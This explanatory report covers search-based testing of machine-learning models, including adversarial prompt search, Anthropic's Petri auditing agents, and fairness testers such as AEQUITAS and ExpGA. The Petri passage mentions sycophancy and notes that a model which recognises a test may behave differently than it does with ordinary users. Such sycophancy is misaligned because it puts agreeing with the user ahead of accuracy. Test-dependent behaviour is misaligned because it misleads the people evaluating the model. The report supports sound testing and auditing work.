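To see how this could work for wrong answers, imagine a grid with the topic of a question along one side and its length along the other. Each cell holds the question that has caused the worst answer so far. The search repeats these steps:

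1. Pick a stored question at random, such as a short one about geography.
2. Choose a different cell to fill, such as long questions about history, favouring cells with weak results.
3. Ask a language model to rewrite the question to fit that cell, and discard the result if it is too similar to the original.
4. Put the new question to the model under test.
5. Ask a judge model to compare the answer with the answer to the question already in the cell, and keep whichever question led to the worse one.

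DeepHyperion measured each mutated digit to find its cell, while this method chooses the cell first and so needs no program to classify questions. But if the rewriting model produces a question on a topic other than the one requested, that question ends up in the wrong cell.

The judge compares two answers instead of scoring each one. Samvelyan and colleagues cite evidence that language models agree with people more often on comparisons than on scores, and note that a fixed scale stops being useful once a prompt reaches the maximum. They take a majority vote over several comparisons, and they swap the order of the answers because a judge may favour whichever comes first.

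They also measured agreement on whether 100 responses were unsafe. Labels from GPT-4, which they used to check the results, matched people's labels 81% of the time, and people agreed with each other 83% of the time. These figures may not apply to factual questions, where the judge needs the right answer to assess a response. If the judge and the tested model make the same factual error, the search will miss it. If only the judge is wrong, the search may fill the grid with questions that the model answered correctly.

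### Auditing agents

Automated auditing agents use a language model as the tester. One open-source example is *Petri* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. A researcher describes in ordinary language what to investigate, and an auditor model creates a simulated situation and converses with the model under test. A judge model scores the transcripts, and people review the most worrying ones.

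In the first trial of Petri, Anthropic tested 14 leading models with 111 sets of instructions. It looked mostly for behaviours that go beyond ordinary mistakes, but also for sycophancy, in which a model puts agreeing with the user ahead of accuracy. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

Petri partly resembles a search because, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), its agents adjust their tactics during a conversation, so each reply influences the next test message. However, Anthropic doesn't describe a population, a queue or a rule for carrying promising prompts from one conversation to the next. The auditor model selects what to try, which is closer to a human tester exploring a program than to a genetic algorithm.

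The tool also depends on its two helper models, the auditor and the judge. Open Source For You's *Anthropic Launches Petri Tool To Automate AI Safety Audits* notes that the judge may be biased and that the auditor may accidentally reveal that the conversation is a test. A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would with an ordinary user.

### Guided search against plain sampling

Only some of these methods are searches in the strict sense, where the tool uses the results of earlier tests to choose which inputs to keep and change.

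| Method | What earlier results change | Search in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues' fuzzer | Which texts stay in the queue | Yes |
| STELLAR | Which lists of features survive and reproduce | Yes |
| Rainbow Teaming | Which prompt each cell holds | Yes |
| LLMORPH | Nothing | No, a fixed set of tests |
| Petri | What the auditor says next in a conversation | Only partly |

Sorokin and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of guided search with plain sampling. They gave each method two hours and averaged the results over six runs. Random testing picked features at random, and combinatorial testing chose lists of features to cover different combinations of four, without either method using the results of earlier tests. Navigation and car control each had an open-source version and an industrial version from BMW, where three of the four researchers work.

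| System and model | STELLAR | Combinatorial | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source navigation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 152 | 72 | 71 |
| Open-source navigation, GPT-4o | 47 | 22 | 22 |
| Open-source navigation, GPT-5 | 209 | 49 | 56 |
| BMW navigation, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 245 | 144 | 148 |
| BMW navigation, GPT-4o | 152 | 97 | 103 |
| BMW navigation, GPT-5 | 191 | 126 | 123 |
| Open-source car control, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56 | 46 | 16 |
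| Open-source car control, GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 19 |
| Open-source car control, GPT-5 | 133 | 66 | 40 |

On these three systems, STELLAR found 1.5 to 4.3 times as many failures as random testing. This is good evidence that feedback can help when each test takes several seconds. In car control, however, combinatorial testing also found far more failures than random testing, so a better choice of features accounts for much of STELLAR's lead there. The judge's errors could also inflate STELLAR's totals, since only STELLAR selects for low scores.

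Guided search mostly lost its advantage on BMW's car-control prototype. With GPT-5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, it was not significantly better than unguided testing. Sorokin and colleagues report that all their guided methods were significantly better with GPT-4o, but in their table one of those methods averaged 278 failures, compared with 281 for random testing.

STELLAR's failures also weren't more varied than those from random testing. Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures into clusters and took equally large samples from each method. On the four navigation and car-control systems, STELLAR's samples covered an average of 78% of the clusters, compared with 82% for random testing. A version of STELLAR that rewards distance from earlier failures and regularly adds unfamiliar candidates covered 83%, but it generally found fewer failures than the standard version. Equal samples measure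 how varied a typical batch of failures is, although STELLAR's full results may cover more clusters because they contain more failures.

It is also fair to compare methods at equal token use, because many online services charge by the token. Suppose a guided step uses 3,000 tokens and a fresh prompt uses 1,000, so 900,000 tokens buy either 300 guided steps or 900 fresh prompts. If the guided steps find 30 failures and the fresh prompts find 40, guided search finds more failures per test but fewer for the same money. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* argues for this comparison in program search, where the number of tokens used per proposal depends on both the strategy and the task.

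The size of the budget can also matter. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion*, compared three evolutionary strategies for writing programs on five tasks. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single starting point was the best with 40. Two hours was a reasonable budget for Sorokin and colleagues, but a ranking based on one budget may not hold for a tester with ten minutes or a week.

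Fuzzing and genetic-algorithm tools no longer need images, but feedback from inside the network has contributed little to that change. The clearest gains came from testing two kinds of in-car assistant with black-box search over hand-chosen features. For general question answering and code, it is much less certain that guided search finds more real failures than sampling varied prompts with the same resources.

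## What must be supplied to build such a tool for a new domain?

The search loop works on almost any kind of input, but a tester using it in a new domain has to supply the parts around it. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, reduce an ordinary fuzzer to six functions, from loading the seeds to deciding when to stop. None of these checks whether an input makes sense or whether an output is correct, so for a neural network the tester has to add both checks.

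| Part | Purpose | What goes wrong if it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Input representation | Stores inputs in a form that the search can change | Small steps become meaningless. If a form stores jobs as code numbers, adding 1 can turn a nurse into a welder. |
| Mutation operators | Make new inputs from old ones | The search can't reach some failures, such as those of high earners if no operator changes income. |
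| Validity check | Rejects inputs that could not occur | The tool reports failures on impossible cases. |
| Oracle | Decides whether an output is wrong | Correct outputs count as failures, or real failures go unnoticed. |
| Guidance signal | Shows which inputs are worth keeping | The search does no better than chance, or improves something unrelated to failure. |
| Measure of distinct failures | Groups failures that have the same cause | One fault looks like thousands. |
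| Budget | Limits the time or the number of model runs | A run that is too short can make a good tool look useless. |

Several of these parts were easy to supply for images, because a limit on pixel changes stood in for the validity check and the seed's label served as the oracle. In other domains, a builder might use a trained validator or a judge model instead, but both make errors.

### A loan model tested by hand

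Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications, and a tester wants to find applicants whose decision changes when only their sex changes. All the numbers in this example are invented. The form has five fields, with money in thousands:

| Field | Permitted values | Largest mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 70 | 3 |
| Years employed | 0 to (age − 18) | 3 |
| Income | 10 to 100 | 5 |
| Loan | 5 to 50 | 5 |
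| Sex | male or female | none, because every test tries both |

The validity check limits years employed, on the assumption that no applicant started work before 18. Crossover swaps fields between two applicants, but it always moves age and years employed together. Otherwise it could combine one applicant's age of 27 with another's 16 years of employment, implying that the person started work at 11.

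The model approves a loan if the applicant scores at least 50 points:

points for a man = income − loan + 2 × years employed

points for a woman = income − loan + years employed

The fault is that each year of employment counts double for men. The tester doesn't know this and sees only the points. The oracle requires both versions of an applicant to get the same decision. Fitness is the gap between the two versions' points, and selection picks applicants with probability proportional to that gap.

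| Generation | Applicant | Age | Years employed | Income | Loan | Points as a man | Points as a woman | Gap | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 27 | 4 | 45 | 15 | 38 | 34 | 4 | both refused |
| Start | B | 35 | 16 | 32 | 27 | 37 | 21 | 16 | both refused |
| Start | C | 40 | 6 | 70 | 15 | 67 | 61 | 6 | both approved |
| Start | D | 41 | 10 | 28 | 12 | 36 | 26 | 10 | both refused |
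| 1 | E | 35 | 16 | 28 | 12 | 48 | 32 | 16 | both refused |
| 1 | F | 41 | 10 | 32 | 27 | 25 | 15 | 10 | both refused |
| 1 | G | 35 | 16 | 70 | 15 | 87 | 71 | 16 | both approved |
| 1 | H | 40 | 6 | 32 | 27 | 17 | 11 | 6 | both refused |
| 2 | I | 35 | 16 | 32 | 12 | 52 | 36 | 16 | man approved, woman refused |
| 2 | J | 41 | 10 | 28 | 27 | 21 | 11 | 10 | both refused |
| 2 | K | 37 | 16 | 70 | 27 | 75 | 59 | 16 | both approved |
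| 2 | L | 40 | 6 | 32 | 15 | 29 | 23 | 6 | both refused |

The initial selection chances are 11% for A, 44% for B, 17% for C and 28% for D. Suppose the draw picks B twice and C and D once each. One copy of B swaps income and loan with D, producing E and F, and the other does the same with C, producing G and H. A mutation would then add three years to G's employment, but the validity check rejects it because a 35-year-old with 19 years of employment would have started at 16.

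Suppose the draw in the second generation picks each applicant once. E and F swap incomes, and G and H swap loans. Mutation raises K's age from 35 to 37, which changes no points but allows three more years of employment later. Applicant I is the first failure, because the bank would lend 12,000 to the man and refuse the woman.

The gap is only a rough guide, because five applicants have a gap of 16 but only applicant I has one score on each side of 50. A better fitness function would subtract from the gap the distance between 50 and the midpoint of the two scores. E would then score 16 − 10 = 6 and G would score 16 − 29 = −13, so the search would spend more time near E.

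### What flipping one attribute can and cannot test

On this form, a test can change any applicant's sex and still describe a person who could exist, but this may not be true of other protected attributes. If the test changed applicant I's age from 35 to 25 and left the other fields alone, the applicant would have started work at 9.

According to *TabChange* (Dahal and Kacker, 2026), existing fairness-testing tools flip a protected attribute and ignore its links to other attributes. Its method first measures how much the protected attribute reveals about the others, and flips it directly if the link is weak. If the link is strong, one network compresses the record while a second is trained to recover the attribute from the compressed version. Training continues until the second network can no longer recover it well, and a decoder then rebuilds the record with the new value. The main measure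 was the share of changed records that were both natural and closer to the original than those from rival methods. The new method did best in 8 of 11 tests that changed one attribute and 3 of 4 that changed several. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) also updates dependent attributes when it flips a protected one.

These adjustments make the person more realistic but also change what the test measures. If women in the data earn less than men, a method might lower the applicant's income when it changes "male" to "female". The model might then refuse the loan because of the income, and the bank could say that it treats everyone on that income alike. A tool that adjusts other fields should therefore report each change.

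The oracle also checks only individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar decisions. A model that never receives the applicant's sex passes every such test. But as Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay point out in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (2018), other fields can reveal a protected attribute, as when an applicant's neighbourhood indicates their ethnicity. A model that doesn't receive applicants' sex could still approve 60% of men and 45% of women. Group fairness compares such rates, and *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) notes that tools which search for individual cases usually don't measure them. *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* (2026) adds that communities may disagree about what fairness requires, which no search method can settle.

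### AEQUITAS and ExpGA

Tools of this kind started with random sampling. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, which needs only a description of the valid inputs to generate its tests. If 1% of all possible records are discriminatory, meaning that the decision changes with the protected attribute, 300 random records have a 95% chance of including at least one. But random sampling finds discriminatory records slowly and can cover only a tiny fraction of a large input space. The datasets in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) allow up to 4.13 × 10¹⁵ different records, which would take about 130,000 years to check at a thousand per second.

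AEQUITAS, the tool that Udeshi and colleagues built, adds a local search:

1. Sample records at random and test each one with every value of the protected attribute.
2. Start from a record whose decision changed. Pick one of its other features and move it up or down by 1.
3. Test the new record in the same way, and save it if its decision changes.
4. Continue from the new record, whether or not it was saved.

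A small change to a record usually changes a model's output only slightly, so the neighbours of a discriminatory record are probably discriminatory too, and the tool relies on this. Its most advanced version also learns which features to change and in which direction. Each time a change to a feature succeeds, the tool adds 0.001 to the probability of picking that feature and rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. With ten features, one success raises a feature's probability from 0.1 to about 0.1009.

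Udeshi and colleagues tested AEQUITAS on six classifiers trained on about 32,000 US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with gender as the protected attribute. The share of discriminatory records it generated was 4 to 20 times higher than with random testing. Much of this gain came from searching near earlier failures. On a classifier designed to be fair, random testing had a success rate of 3.45%, local search without learning reached 39.4%, and the most advanced version reached 70.32%.

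*Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes ExpGA, which uses a genetic algorithm much like the one in the loan example. ExpGA chooses its seeds with LIME, which ranks features by their influence on one decision, and keeps records in which the protected attribute ranks high, about a fifth of the total. Fitness is the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to the same label for the two paired records. Using probabilities partly solves the problem with applicant G, because the two probabilities are close together when a model is almost certain about both versions.

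The experiments compared ExpGA with three other tools, AEQUITAS, SG and ADF, on census, credit and bank-marketing records. SG uses a constraint solver, and ADF follows the gradient, so it works only on neural networks. Each tool had an hour per run, and the results were averaged over 30 runs. The table shows the results for a neural network trained on the census data, with gender as the protected attribute.

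| Tool | Records tested | Discriminatory records | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGA | 491,323 | 141,049 | 28.7% |
| ADF | 116,119 | 24,974 | 21.5% |
| SG | 7,070 | 871 | 12.3% |
| AEQUITAS | 85,629 | 1,797 | 2.1% |

ExpGA found 5.6 times as many discriminatory records as ADF, mostly because it tested 4.2 times as many records in the hour. Its success rate was only a third higher. On the bank data, SG had a higher success rate than ExpGA (69% against 58%) but found less than a tenth as many discriminatory records.

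Fan and colleagues also replaced the genetic algorithm with random exploration from the same seeds. The success rate never exceeded 6%, and each discriminatory record took six times as long to find. This is good evidence that the evolutionary search helped, since the choice of seeds can't explain the difference.

ExpGA worked less well on film reviews, where it swaps words such as "actor" and "actress". With small text classifiers, between 1.5% and 5.7% of its tests succeeded. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of synonyms that fit a sentence. They report that ExpGA was still at least five times faster than MT-NLP, an earlier text tool. But they took MT-NLP's figures from its own paper, so differences in hardware or set-up may have affected the comparison.

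The published algorithms for AEQUITAS and ExpGA do not check that fields such as age and years employed are compatible. Udeshi and colleagues say that AEQUITAS produces no false positives, but this is true only in the sense that the model does give the two records different outputs, and one or both records may describe a person who could not exist.

Retraining on ExpGA's findings again looked more effective when tested on stored failures than in a new search. After retraining on the census data, changing gender still changed the decision for only 0.1% of 1,000 stored records. But when Fan and colleagues ran ExpGA on the retrained network, 11.1% of its tests still produced a failure.

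Newer tools address other weaknesses. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) cites Latent Imitator, which aims to generate natural-looking discriminatory records for black-box models. PyFair, the tool in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), joins two copies of a network and uses a constraint solver to search for a pair of records that get different decisions. If the solver rules out every path through the joined network, and the encoding is exact, no such pair exists. A fuzzer or genetic algorithm cannot prove this, however long it runs. But the number of paths can grow very quickly with network size, so exhaustive checks are practical mainly for small networks.

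### How to tell whether a new tool works

Klees and colleagues examined 32 papers on fuzzers for ordinary software and found problems in every evaluation. They then compared AFL with AFLFast, a modified version, to see how much common shortcuts matter. Two small utilities, nm and cxxfilt, provided these examples:

| Shortcut | Result with the shortcut | Result of a fuller test |
|---|---|---|
| One run each (nm) | AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs, AFLFast about 800 | Over 30 runs, the medians were about 400 and 1,250 |
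| Six hours (nm) | AFLFast found 4, AFL found none | After 24 hours, AFL had found 14 and AFLFast 8 |
| One starting file (nm) | From an empty file, AFLFast found 1,239 and AFL 448 | From a valid file, they found 24 and 23 |
| Counting crashes (cxxfilt) | 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL considered unique | Almost all came from nine bugs |

Each of the first three shortcuts could lead a tester to choose the wrong tool or see a large difference where there is almost none. The last can make a tool look thousands of times more productive than it is. On cxxfilt, AFLFast found significantly more crashing inputs than AFL, but the difference in the number of bugs was not statistically significant.

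The loan tool should first be compared with random search, using the same amount of time or the same number of model runs. Random search needs the same seeds and validity check, or their benefits will be wrongly attributed to the genetic algorithm. Random search should also be able to mutate its own mutants, which some of the random baselines for image fuzzers probably couldn't do.

Each method then needs repeated runs. Klees and colleagues used at least 30 for most comparisons, but *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) found that none of the fuzzer studies it listed had used that many. A Mann–Whitney test can then assess whether chance alone would explain the difference between the methods. The statistic Â₁₂ measures the size of that difference as the probability that a random run of one tool beats a random run of the other, counting each tie as half a win, so a value of 0.5 means no advantage.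 If the new tool finds 5, 7 and 9 faults in three runs and random search finds 4, 6 and 8, the new tool wins six of the nine possible pairings, so Â₁₂ is 0.67.

People should also check a sample of the failures. Loan officers could look at 100 of the tool's failing applicants mixed with 100 real ones, without seeing the model's decisions, and mark any that seem impossible. The real applicants serve as a control. If the officers mark 30 of the generated applicants and 5 of the real ones as impossible, the tool has a validity problem, but a smaller one than the 30 alone would suggest.

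Counting distinct faults is harder for a network than for a program. Klees and colleagues counted bugs by finding which code change stopped each crash. In the loan example, giving men and women the same points per year of employment would remove every failure, so 10,000 failing applicants would still be one fault. For a trained network, the tester can plant several known faults, as Dunn and colleagues did with biased sets of images, and count how many the tool exposes. For unknown faults, the tester can group failures by their features and retrain on one group. If the failures in another group disappear too, the groups may share a cause, though retraining can change the network in other ways. ExpGA's discriminatory records covered a wider area on a two-dimensional plot than its rivals' did, but that area measures how varied the records are, not how many faults caused them.

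Finally, the tester should confirm the failures on real data. The failure on Applicant I suggests that the model may treat men and women differently when they have low incomes and long employment. The bank can take real past applications of this kind, change only the applicant's sex, and see whether the decision changes. If it never does, the tool may have found a fault that hardly ever affects anyone.

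### Why a failure count is not a failure rate

The share of a tool's tests that fail depends on where it searches. Udeshi and colleagues also estimated the share of all possible records that were discriminatory by sampling them uniformly, so their results can be compared directly:

| Classifier | Share of AEQUITAS's tests that were discriminatory | Estimated share of all possible records |
|---|---|---|
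| Fair SVM | 70.32% | 3.86% |
| Ensemble | 37.9% | 7.73% |
| Random forest | 34.98% | 8.84% |
| Decision tree | 6.65% | 0.48% |
| Neural network | 2.90% | 0.39% |
| SVM | 1.22% | 0.33% |

The search raised the share about 18-fold for Fair SVM but only about 4-fold for the random forest, so a tester can't convert one column into the other with a fixed factor. The order also changes, since Fair SVM, which was designed to be fair, looks the worst by far in the search results, but the ensemble and the random forest discriminate on about twice as many of the possible records. The search probably did so well on Fair SVM because its discriminatory records lie close together, so finding one makes it easy to find more.

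Even the second column doesn't show how often real people would be affected. Uniform sampling gives every combination of features the same weight, including combinations that are rare or impossible. The rate in use depends on who applies:

failure rate in use = sum over all groups of (share of applicants in the group × failure rate in the group)

Suppose 2% of the bank's applicants have low incomes and long employment, and changing the recorded sex would change the decision for 40% of them, but for only 0.1% of everyone else. The failure rate in use is therefore 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.9%. If a search ran 90% of its tests on the first group, about 36% of its tests would fail.

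To estimate the rate in use, the bank should draw applicants at random from its real applications and test each one with both values. If none of 3,000 applicants fail, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. The search is instead meant to find the groups where failures are concentrated. A random sample of 3,000 would include only about 60 applicants from the 2% group. A low overall rate can still affect many people. At 0.9%, the decision would depend on sex for about 900 of every 100,000 applicants.
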